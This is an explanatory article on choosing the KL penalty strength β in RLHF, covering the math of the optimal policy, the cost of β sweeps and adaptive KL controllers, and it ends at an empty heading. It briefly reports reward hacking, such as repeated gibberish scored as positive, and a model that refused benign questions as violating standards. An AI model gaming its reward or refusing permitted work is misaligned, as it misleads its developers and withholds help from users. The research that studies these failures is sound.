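# The cost of tuning the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the alternatives

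## What the KL penalty does and why no single strength suits every model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when they can recognize a good answer but cannot write a rule that defines one, as is usually the case with tone, tact or the right amount of detail. ChatGPT made the method famous, and it is still a standard stage in turning a raw language model into a usable assistant.

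In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward pushes the model towards answers that score well, and a penalty keeps it close to the model it started as. The penalty measures distance using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a number, β, sets how heavily that distance counts. Developers rarely know the best β before training, so they commonly train the same model several times at different values and keep the best version. These repeated runs are expensive, and they are needed because of how the penalty works mathematically.

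### The three steps of RLHF

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps: train a model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against that reward model. For example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used these steps in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) to train models that summarize Reddit posts.

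The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives and hasn't been trained specifically to carry out requests, so developers train it to reproduce examples of the output they want. Stiennon and colleagues used posts paired with the posters' own summaries.

In the second step, a labeler sees a post with two summaries and picks the better one. The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the model so that the difference between two summaries' rewards matches the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. A difference of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, a difference of 1 to 73%, and a difference of 3 to 95%. Because training uses only these differences, the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards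 so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

The third step is the reinforcement learning itself. The language model, now called the policy, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For each prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and training shifts probability among those responses.

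### A penalty on distance

The reward model is only a proxy for what people want. It learned from a limited number of comparisons of text written by earlier models. The third step searches for whatever scores highest, and can end up with text unlike anything in those comparisons, where a high score is little evidence of quality. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the proxy reward while true quality stays flat or falls.

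The standard safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and penalize the policy for moving away from it. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(p/q) over many responses sampled from the policy, where p is a response's probability under the policy and q is its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

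A policy that drops one of those two responses altogether has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats, while a policy that puts all its probability on a response to which the reference model gave one chance in a million has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. The penalty is therefore largest for text that the reference model would almost never write, which is also where a reward model is least reliable.

The full objective, for each prompt, is:

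expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this penalty for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues write that it also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single stock response.

The training program estimates the divergence from a sampled response instead of computing it over every possible one. It runs the response through both models and subtracts the log-probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how implementations spread the penalty over the tokens, while the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end. β therefore weighs a single score against a sum that grows with length. If a policy drifts by 0.1 nats per token,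 the total is 2.4 nats over a 24-token reply and 100 nats over a 1,000-token essay, so a β that suits short replies can constrain long ones far more tightly.

### Too little and too much

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a GPT-2 model without a KL penalty to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The resulting policy continued quite different passages with the same string of gibberish, ending in "easily easily easily!" The classifier gave these outputs a mean score of about +8, equivalent to 99.97% confidence that the text was positive. Adding a bonus for varied output only made the gibberish a little more varied.

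Failures in real use tend to be harder to spot. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies at a range of β values and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Policies that moved slightly away from the reference model improved. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted. For the most heavily optimized policies, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human judgement, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the problem.

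If β is too large, the penalty outweighs any available reward and the policy ends up close to the reference model, so the training run achieves little. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the limits for both large and small β when a faulty automatic checker scores the answers. As β grows, the share of bad answers settles near the reference model's share. As β shrinks, that share can get arbitrarily close to 100% if the checker's errors favour bad answers, though it stays below 100% for any β above zero.

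### The best policy at a given β

The objective has an exact solution, and most of what anyone can say in general about β follows from it. Fix a prompt. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y, π₀(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ π(y) · ( r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) )

Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

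J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The quantity π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution except that it sums to some number Z instead of to 1. Dividing by Z repairs that and gives a proper distribution,

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ πᵦ)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = πᵦ, so πᵦ is the unique best policy. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1.

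Physicists have long known this expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* calls it the "reward-tilted reference". *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives from the last equation that training with a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution, and that choosing β means choosing the target.

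For example, suppose a question has one correct answer and the reference model gives it probability 0.1. The correct answer earns reward 1, and every other answer earns 0. The wrong answers keep their combined weight of 0.9, because exp(0) is 1, and the correct answer's weight becomes 0.1 × exp(1/β).

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Probability of the correct answer | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
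| 10 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

At β = 10, training achieves almost nothing. As β falls from 1 to 0.2, the model goes from usually wrong to nearly always right, and lowering β below 0.1 adds very little. The useful range is narrow, and the values 0.1 and 1 in the set-up determine where it lies.

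β sits inside an exponential, so small differences in reward can have enormous effects. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses that the reference model finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the optimal policy makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ times likelier, a number with 44 digits. If that 0.1 is a real difference in quality, the developer may be content. If it is noise in a reward model, the noise decides the output.

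When the reference model does favour a response with lower reward, β determines whether the trained model prefers that response or the one with higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two good regions of response space, one with reward 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, the other with reward 1.0 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. The two are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the preference did switch to the higher-reward region between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

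Dividing the reward by β also explains how the penalty blocks gibberish and when it fails to. Suppose a string of near-random tokens has a reference probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ and the reward model overrates it by 8 points relative to ordinary text. The string becomes more likely than ordinary text once 8/β exceeds 200, which happens when β drops below 0.04. The threshold would be different with another reference model, or with a reward model that makes different errors.

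### β depends on the units of the reward

The optimal policy depends on reward and β only through their ratio. Multiplying every reward by 10 at β = 1 therefore gives the same policy as lowering β to 0.1 with the original rewards. In the example above, this raises the correct answer's probability from 0.23 to 0.9996. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, because the rescaling by Z cancels the constant. A reported value such as β = 0.05 means little unless the report also gives the spread of the rewards.

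*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) studies training in which hints help the model find more correct solutions. It shows that such hints can act as a hidden multiplier α on the reward. After normalization, the penalty's effective weight is the intended weight divided by α. Changing the learning rate cannot undo this, because the learning rate scales reward and penalty together.

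The simulation varied α from 1/16 to 64. With α above 1, the intended objective (reward minus the properly weighted penalty) peaked at around step 70 and then fell, while the distorted objective that training actually optimized kept rising. With α below 1, training levelled off at a much lower reward. The runs with large α reached higher raw reward, so someone who cared little about distance from the reference model might have preferred them, though even that person would not have chosen the effective penalty on purpose.

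Published coefficients differ for the same reason. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), which fine-tunes language models against data on human reading, used coefficients of 5, 50 and 500. These are far above the usual values in RLHF because its reward, a negative mean squared error, was large in magnitude. Learned reward models vary less in scale, but two of them can rank every pair of responses identically while one predicts the preferences with more confidence. The more confident model has wider gaps between its rewards and needs a larger β to produce the same policy.

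Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's own responses. This removes arbitrary multipliers in the reward, but the right β still depends on how good the reference model already is.

### The same target needs a different β for each model

Dymetman's paper, published in May 2026, isolates this dependence in the simplest setting, where a checker marks each answer valid (reward 1) or invalid (reward 0). This is the setting of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program that checks mathematics or code replaces the learned reward model. Call the reference model's share of valid answers A and the desired share μ. The optimal policy reaches μ when

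1/β = log( μ / (1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A) / A )

The first term describes the goal and the second the starting point. For a goal of 90% valid answers, the formula gives:

| Valid answers before training | β that yields 90% | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 90% | infinite | 0 |

The value in the last row is infinite because that model is already at the target, so the right penalty forbids any movement. The last column shows that the three models need to move different distances, so a fixed allowance of KL would transfer no better than a fixed β.

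The β of 0.23 that brings a 10% model to 90% would bring a model that starts at 50% to almost 99%, and one that starts at 1% to 45%. An experimenter who compares base models at one shared β is therefore comparing different targets as well as different models, a criticism Dymetman makes explicitly. The same arithmetic applies within a single dataset, because the optimum holds for each prompt separately. With one β, the model ends up answering an easy question correctly almost every time and a hard one mostly incorrectly.

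Rescaling the reward as Ziegler and colleagues did reduces the differences in β between models but doesn't eliminate them. Dividing a valid-or-invalid reward by its standard deviation under the reference model widens the reward gap between valid and invalid outputs to 3.3 for the 10% model and 2 for the 50% model. The β that reaches 90% becomes 0.76 for the 10% model and 0.91 for the 50% model, and it is still infinite for the 90% model.

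Dymetman suggests estimating A from a batch of the reference model's answers, picking a target μ, and using the formula to compute β. For binary rewards, this takes little compute and looks worth trying, but there are two obstacles to relying on it.

The formula describes the best of all conceivable distributions, and a real network may be unable to represent that distribution or to find it. Dymetman built a toy model over 27 three-token sequences, 9 of them valid, with a policy too simple to express the ideal solution. As β fell, the policy put almost all its probability on valid sequences, but on fewer of them. At β = 0.2 it had 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at β = 0.1 it had 97% on one. The ideal solution would have spread probability over all nine. In a larger experiment, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy for their sentiment task and found that their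 trained policies were well short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. They also found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which led them to adjust β during training in some experiments.

The other, more basic obstacle is deciding how far the policy should move. The formula only predicts how far the best policy for a given reward moves at each β. With a reliable checker, developers can set a goal in advance, such as 90% valid outputs. With a learned reward model, the policy should stop where higher reward no longer reflects better quality. That point depends on the reward model's errors on text the policy has not yet written, so developers generally find it by training policies at several penalty strengths and having people, or some better judge, evaluate the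 outputs.

A value of β tuned for one model may also suit another, particularly if the two are closely related and share a reward model, but there is no mathematical reason to count on this. A stronger base model, a reward model trained on more comparisons, longer responses or harder prompts changes one of the quantities that β is weighed against, so the same β produces a different trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

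## What a search over β costs

Two early papers published their searches over β, and their best values differ by a factor of at least ten. The teams used different models, rewards and judges, so neither result works well as a general default. As both papers show, a search requires a separate training run for every candidate value and a way to decide which resulting model is best.

### Two early sweeps

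For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues ran a sweep (a set of training runs that differ in one or more settings) and had people rate the resulting models' answers. Both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor models, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. They trained the final models with β = 0.02 at all three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters).

In a second sweep, the team tested whether a stronger penalty could stop reinforcement learning from damaging the model's scores on standard language tests, such as reading comprehension. They raised β as high as 2, a hundred times its usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter (1.3B) model. The damage remained, and the reward dropped sharply. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better but added another coefficient to tune.

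In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler replacement for PPO and swept β for their PPO baseline. They trained 7B LLaMA models using low-rank adapters (LoRA), small added matrices that are trained while the original weights stay frozen. The scores below come from a reward model, so higher is better and the zero point is arbitrary.

| β | Average reward | Shortfall from the best |
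|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.86 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | −2.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | −2.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | −2.77 | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | −2.24 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | −1.85 | none |
| 0.25 | −2.07 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | −2.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.35 | −2.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | −2.13 | 0.28 |

The best value here is 0.2, while InstructGPT's best values fall in the range where these runs did worst. Several differences could contribute. The reward models were different, and their scores were probably on different scales. InstructGPT also used pretraining text to restrain the policy. It allowed responses of up to 1,000 tokens, whereas Mukobi and colleagues capped responses at 64 tokens when training with their own method. If their PPO runs had the same cap, the shorter responses would have needed a larger β. People judged the results of one sweep, while a reward model scored those of the other.

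The scores in the table are also imprecise. Each is an average over 400 responses. The rewards of the team's RLHF model had a standard deviation of 1.76 on test prompts, so the standard error of each average would be about 0.09. The gap between β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 is then less than two standard errors, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The sweep gives good reason to avoid values of 0.1 and below in that set-up, but little reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.25.

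### Counting the runs

A full search over β costs:

total = (values of β × combinations of other settings × seeds) × cost per run + cost of evaluating every resulting model

A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the prompts and the sampling of responses. Repeating a run with several seeds shows how much of the difference between two settings is due to chance. Testing five values of β with three learning rates, using three seeds for each combination, takes 45 runs and produces 45 models to evaluate.

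The number of seeds is the easiest factor to cut, but cutting it can make the rest of the search useless. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) varied β for PPO and their own new algorithm, using 1B models. Final reward did not change smoothly with distance from the reference model, and they attributed most of the differences to noise. They lacked the compute for large sweeps or many repeats.

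A careful comparison of β values might need several runs per value, because results vary with the random seed. Suppose the true gap between two values of β is as large as the standard deviation between runs with different seeds. Each value then needs eight seeds for the gap to equal two standard errors of the difference. A five-value sweep would take 40 runs, even with every other setting fixed.

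### Why the learning rate belongs in the search

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. It affects which β works best because a training run often ends before the policy reaches the optimum for its β.

Consider two responses whose rewards differ by 1. Let d be the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the better response above their value in the reference model. At the optimum, d = 1/β. Suppose an idealized optimizer adjusts these log odds directly (a method called natural gradient ascent). Each update then changes d by

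learning rate × (1 − β·d)

Starting from d = 0, with small updates, this gives

d = (1/β) × (1 − exp(−β × learning rate × number of updates))

| Learning rate × updates | d at β = 0.1 | d at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 63 |
| No limit | 10 | 100 |

In the first row, a tenfold change in β makes almost no difference, because the run ends before the penalty has grown large enough to matter. In the third row, the same change moves the policy more than six times as far. Someone who sweeps β at a low learning rate could therefore conclude that β hardly matters, which would no longer be true with a higher learning rate or longer training.

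Real training can also become unstable, which this calculation leaves out. In InstructGPT's learning-rate sweep for the 1.3B and 6B models, every run without pretraining text diverged at learning rates above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶. Mixing in the text made training less sensitive to the learning rate. In the SuperHF sweep, reward fell at low β, although the ideal policy's reward can only rise as β falls. Mukobi and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training. Across their hyperparameter sweeps, 37% of the RLHF runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward.

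A joint search over five values of β and three learning rates takes 15 runs. Searching one setting at a time takes seven, since the two searches share a run, but it can miss the best combination. Mukobi and colleagues varied β while keeping every other setting at its value from their best RLHF run, and their standard RLHF set-up used β = 0.2. Those settings may therefore have suited 0.2 better than the other values of β they tried.

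### Why the reward cannot choose β

The easiest way to choose a model would be to keep the one with the highest reward. With ideal training, this would always select the smallest β. The derivative of the optimal policy's expected reward with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under that policy, which is never negative. Weakening the penalty therefore never lowers the expected reward, whether or not the answers get better.

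Subtracting the penalty before comparing models still favors smaller values of β. For any given policy, a smaller β subtracts less, so the best attainable value of the full objective also rises as β falls.

In the sweep by Stiennon and colleagues, the reward scores eventually ran against human judgement, so choosing β by reward could have selected some of the worst summaries. The failure can also be obvious from the output. With β = 0, a model trained by the SuperHF method answered a question about how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream by saying that the user's content "violates our community standards". It gave the same or a similar reply to almost every question from a dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers.

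A second reward model is a limited safeguard, because two reward models trained on similar comparisons can make the same mistakes. Mukobi and colleagues scored their sweep with a reward model that they had kept out of training, but in another of their experiments its scores closely tracked those of the training reward model. For the SuperHF method, lowering β raised the score from the held-out reward model but often worsened GPT-4's ratings of qualities such as relevance.

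People, or a judge with different weaknesses, therefore have to compare the models. OpenAI used human ratings to choose β, the batch size and the final PPO checkpoints for InstructGPT. Brown and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to compare their algorithm with PPO at each β. For each dataset and value of β, it judged 32 pairs of responses in both orders, making 64 judgements, and the confidence intervals were wide.

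Measuring a win rate near 50% to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 384 independent comparisons, so five models would need 1,920. If each comparison took a person two minutes, a figure assumed only for illustration, the total would be 64 hours of work. An AI judge costs much less, but someone still has to check that it agrees with people on the kinds of output the sweep produces.

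Evaluation takes computing time even when answers are checked automatically rather than by human labelers. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, scored predictions of protein function against known annotations. Their eight reported protein RL runs took about 56 GPU-days, and evaluating the resulting models took about 20 more, adding more than a third to the training compute.

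### What one run costs

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours, for the reinforcement learning step alone of their 6.7B summarization model. Building the training set also took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and they list time and cost among the limitations of their work.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the computing time for more recent training on mathematics problems. Each run took about 8,000 GPU-hours for a 14B model on 32 Nvidia H20 GPUs, and about 16,000 GPU-hours for a 32B model on 64 of them, so either run lasted about ten days.

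The last column below is arithmetic: it multiplies each cost per run by five. It doesn't describe sweeps that these teams carried out.

| Source | Model | GPU-hours per run | Five values of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukobi and colleagues | 7B, with adapters | 3–6 for most runs | 15–30 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1B | about 20 | about 100 |
| Fesser and colleagues (proteins) | 1.7B and 4B, mostly with adapters | up to 168 | up to 840 |
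| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7B | about 7,680 | about 38,400 |
| Huang and colleagues | 14B | about 8,000 | about 40,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32B | about 16,000 | about 80,000 |

The GPUs range from 2020 hardware to Nvidia H200s, so the hours are not directly comparable. The table still shows why a search over β can be trivial for one team and out of reach for another. Mukobi and colleagues could try ten values on a shared machine in a few days. One run by Stiennon and colleagues, on a model of nearly the same size, took more than a thousand times as many GPU-hours.

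By Huang and colleagues' figures, testing five values of β on the 14B model would occupy 32 GPUs for about 52 days if the runs were done one after another. Testing each value at three learning rates would bring the total to 120,000 GPU-hours, and running each combination with three seeds would bring it to 360,000. For the 32B model, the totals would be 240,000 and 720,000. Stopping runs that have clearly failed would reduce these figures, as Huang and colleagues did when accuracy fell by more than 10%.

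A search over β also uses compute that could go toward longer training. Huang and colleagues continued one 32B run to 3,000 steps, which took 81,204 GPU-hours, roughly as many as the hypothetical five-value search would take at the shorter length.

Published compute totals can understate how much a team used. Fesser and colleagues tried β at 0.0001 and 0.001 for their protein models, and at the larger value they repeated a series of runs that varied the amount of training data. They left these exploratory runs out of their compute accounting because the reported results don't include them. This is reasonable, and they disclose it, but the stated total is lower than the compute they used to find the recipe.

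### When the bill comes again

Every run in the search takes more compute with a larger model. Huang and colleagues trained the 14B model for about 1,000 steps and the 32B model for about 800, which works out to 8 GPU-hours per step for the 14B model and 20 for the 32B. A model 2.3 times larger used 2.5 times as many GPU-hours per step. Because the formula multiplies the compute per run by the number of runs, a search that fits the compute budget at one model size may not fit at the next.

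A new reward model can make an earlier search over β obsolete even if the policy's architecture stays the same, because its scores may have a different spread and it will probably make different errors. Stiennon and colleagues found over-optimization in a β sweep that used an earlier version of their reward model. The sweep showed that the problem existed, but it located the point where quality began to fall only for a reward model they later replaced.

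Such replacements are part of the usual workflow. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting batches of comparisons and retraining their models on all the data gathered. If a team repeated the five-value search on a 14B model in each of three rounds, the searches would take 120,000 GPU-hours, assuming each run used as many as Huang and colleagues' runs did. A team could instead keep the old β, check the new model's outputs, and search again only if they looked wrong. This would take much less compute, but the check would still need a judge that does not share the reward model's errors.

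InstructGPT avoided some of this repetition by using a single 6B reward model for all three policy sizes. The 175B reward models could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, and using them would have greatly increased PPO's compute requirements. Sharing one reward model also removed one reason for the best β to differ between policies.

### How teams avoid the full search

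Few teams run the full grid. Most tune on a small model, try a few widely spaced values, or copy a setting from earlier work. The large totals above therefore reflect a thorough search rather than typical practice.

InstructGPT's team did much of its tuning on the 1.3B model, including its tests of batch size and training length. Because compute was limited, it tried only two learning rates for PPO on the 175B model. Huang and colleagues took the settings for their comparison methods from the original public implementations. Except for the settings they were studying, Brown and colleagues used a software library's defaults, which had been tuned for PPO rather than for their new algorithm.

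A coarse grid needs fewer training runs. Covering the range from 0.001 to 1 takes four values if each is ten times the last, and 11 if each is about double. But the useful range may fall between two neighbouring values. In the earlier example of a question with one correct answer, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raised the probability of that answer from 0.23 to 0.9996. Overshooting like this does little harm if the reward comes from a reliable checker, but if it comes from a flawed reward model, the best policy might lie between the two, and the search would miss it.

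Some searches are coarser still. *Kevin* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write CUDA kernels, low-level programs for Nvidia GPUs. To curb nonsensical and repetitive outputs, the team tried β = 0.001, a value copied from DeepScaleR, and compared it with zero. Reward levelled off with the penalty on, so the team tried other ways of stabilizing training and found that clipping large gradients worked. The comparison was a sensible reason to drop that penalty, but it doesn't show whether β = 0.0001 would have helped without slowing learning.

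Copying a value of β can go wrong when that value is a general default. In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) trained a 2B model to answer questions about satellite images. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. They compared the default β of 0.04 with 0.001, a value taken from a paper on mathematical reasoning.

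| β | Classification | Question answering | Locating objects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 56.3 | 65.8 | 31.4 | 57.2 |
| 0.04 | 53.9 | 63.6 | 30.7 | 57.8 |

The copied value did better on three of the four measures, by at most 2.4 points. These gaps deserve little weight, because the paper describes the comparison as using 16 training examples, but the scores for β = 0.001 are identical to those it lists elsewhere for a model trained on eight. More strikingly, with β = 0.04 the model's answers suddenly became much longer for about 200 training steps and were often nonsensical, which made training extremely slow. A poor choice of β can therefore slow a run as well as lower the quality of its result.

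Evidence also suggests that an approximate β is often good enough. For the SuperHF method, a wide range of values did well on GPT-4's ratings as long as β was not extreme, although the uncertainty was large. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied one setting at a time around a standard recipe. The learning rate had the largest effect, with performance improving up to 10⁻⁶ and declining beyond it. The KL coefficient was the only setting tested that showed no clear performance gaps between its values.

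If that result holds for a team's own set-up, a full search over β would be a poor use of compute, and it would make more sense to tune the learning rate first. But changing one setting at a time cannot rule out an interaction between β and the other settings. As the calculation above shows, β can look unimportant simply because the policy does not move far enough during the run. It is safest to conclude only that β mattered little near that recipe's other settings.

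### Does the best β transfer to larger models?

Tuning β on a small model saves money only if the chosen value also works on the large one. A direct test would sweep β at several model sizes with the same reward model and data, then compare the best values. None of the sweeps described above does this.

InstructGPT offers indirect evidence on whether the best β depends on model size. It used β = 0.02 for models from 1.3B to 175B parameters, and the resulting models were good enough to release. This does not show that 0.02 was the best value at any size, and the paper reports one best range for β rather than a separate optimum for each size. It is more explicit about the weight on the pretraining text, reporting that a single value seemed to work well from the smallest model to the largest.

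*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* calls the KL coefficient β "more transferable" than influential settings such as the learning rate because it has less effect on performance. This supports copying a value of β where performance is insensitive to it, but less so where the choice matters, as it did when people rated InstructGPT's models.

In theory, we should expect some drift because a larger model usually starts with a higher share of good answers, and the formula in the previous section then gives a different β for the same target. Sharing a reward model across sizes, as InstructGPT did, removes differences in the reward's scale but not in the starting share of good answers. The drift may be small enough to ignore, particularly if the small and large models start with similar shares, but a team would have to measure it.

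More is known about transferring the learning rate than about transferring β. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes reliable transfer from small models to large ones as a critical open question. The best-known partial answer it covers is maximal update parametrization, which keeps training dynamics stable as a model gets wider, so that settings found on a narrow model carry over. This method addresses how the weights change during training, but not how far the policy should move before the reward stops being trustworthy.

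*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes a search that takes less compute and stays within one model. The method finds the best learning rate while training only some of the model's blocks (the repeated groups of layers that make it up), then scales that rate to the full model. The best rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trainable blocks when training keeps a high-precision copy of the weights, and to the square root of that number when training updates low-precision weights directly. Going from 4 trainable blocks to 32 would therefore divide the rate by about 8 in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

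For a 6.7B model, this search used about a tenth of the GPU-hours of a full sweep over 20 learning rates. Experiments with verifiable rewards supported the scaling rules, but achieving similar savings when the model generates its own training data, as in RLHF, remains an open problem. The method also covers only the learning rate, so even if it worked equally well for RLHF, a team comparing five values of β would still have to train and evaluate five full models.

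## Controllers that adjust β during training

A developer can let β change during a single run instead of training a separate model for each candidate β. A controller regularly measures a property of the policy, usually its KL divergence from the reference model, and raises or lowers β in response. The developer still has to choose a target for the controller, but no longer has to find the right β.

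### Steering toward a target distance

The best-known controller for language models comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who wanted runs with different random seeds to end at the same distance so that they could compare them. It works as follows:

1. Before training, choose a target KL divergence and a starting β.
2. At each update, measure the policy's KL divergence and compute the relative error, (measured KL − target) / target.
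3. Clip the error so that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
4. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1 × the clipped error.

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which step 3 clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. Clipping stops a single odd measurement from moving β very far. If the KL stays that high, β takes about 35 updates to double and 116 to grow tenfold. At a measured KL of 6.3, the error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%.

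However, the controller adjusts β slowly. At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so the KL is zero and β falls by 2% per update. If the KL stays well below its target for 100 updates, β drops to about 13% of its starting value. Recovery then takes roughly another 100 updates at the maximum rate, during which the policy can overshoot the target.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a similar failure. With the controller on and β starting at 0.05, PPO's reward began to drop partway through training. The paper's explanation is that the policy had moved far from the original model, so the penalty grew until it dominated the reward. PPO without any KL control reached a higher reward, but at a much larger KL. The paper was proposing a rival algorithm, and the controller may not have been tuned carefully, but the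 result shows that a controller can destabilize a run.

### From a penalty to a limit

Choosing a target KL amounts to replacing the penalty with a limit. The problem becomes: maximize expected reward, subject to KL(policy ‖ reference) ≤ κ, where κ is the target. The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the goal and the limit in one expression,

expected reward − β × (KL − κ)

and to look for the policy that maximizes it and the β ≥ 0 that minimizes it. In this role β is called a Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed β, the term β × κ is a constant, so the best policy is the same reward-tilted distribution πᵦ as before. The limit determines which β to use: if the limit restricts the policy at all, β must be the value that puts πᵦ exactly κ nats from the reference model.

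The derivative of the expression with respect to β is κ − KL, so gradient descent raises β when the KL is above κ and lowers it when the KL is below κ. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that the controller above adjusts β in the same way, like a Lagrange multiplier, except that it clips the error and changes β by a percentage instead of an absolute amount.

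The main advantage of a KL target is that it doesn't depend on the reward's scale. In the earlier example of a question with one correct answer, a target of 1.96 nats corresponds to β = 0.2. If a new reward model multiplied every reward by 10, a controller that worked perfectly would settle at β = 2 and produce the same policy, whereas keeping β fixed at 0.2 would produce a different one.

### Choosing the target

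Researchers still have to choose the KL target. Ziegler and colleagues used 6 nats when training a model to write descriptively and 10 nats for writing cheerfully. They found that letting the policy move further gave higher reward but less natural text, the same trade-off a sweep over β explores. For their two summarization tasks, they did not use the controller and fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

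How strict a KL target for the whole response is also depends on the response's length. Their continuations were 24 tokens long, so a target of 6 nats allowed an average of 0.25 nats per token. Over a 1,000-token essay, the same target would allow an average of only 0.006 nats per token.

A KL target that is too large can switch the penalty off. In the earlier setting, where a checker marks each answer valid or invalid, a model that starts with 10% valid answers has to move 1.76 nats to reach 90%. If a developer reuses that target for a model that starts at 50%, the ideal policy can never reach it, because it gets to 100% valid answers after 0.69 nats. The KL stays below the target, so the controller keeps lowering β towards zero. This may be harmless with a reliable checker, but with a flawed reward model it removes the safeguard against exploiting the reward model's errors.

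Some teams have searched for a starting β even when using a controller. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used PPO with adaptive KL control to train models to write in several styles at once. The team searched for a starting β between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded any run that finished more than 20 nats from the original model, because in their experience larger distances went with repetitive reward hacking. A working controller should make the starting β irrelevant in a long enough run.

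### Finding the stopping point within a run

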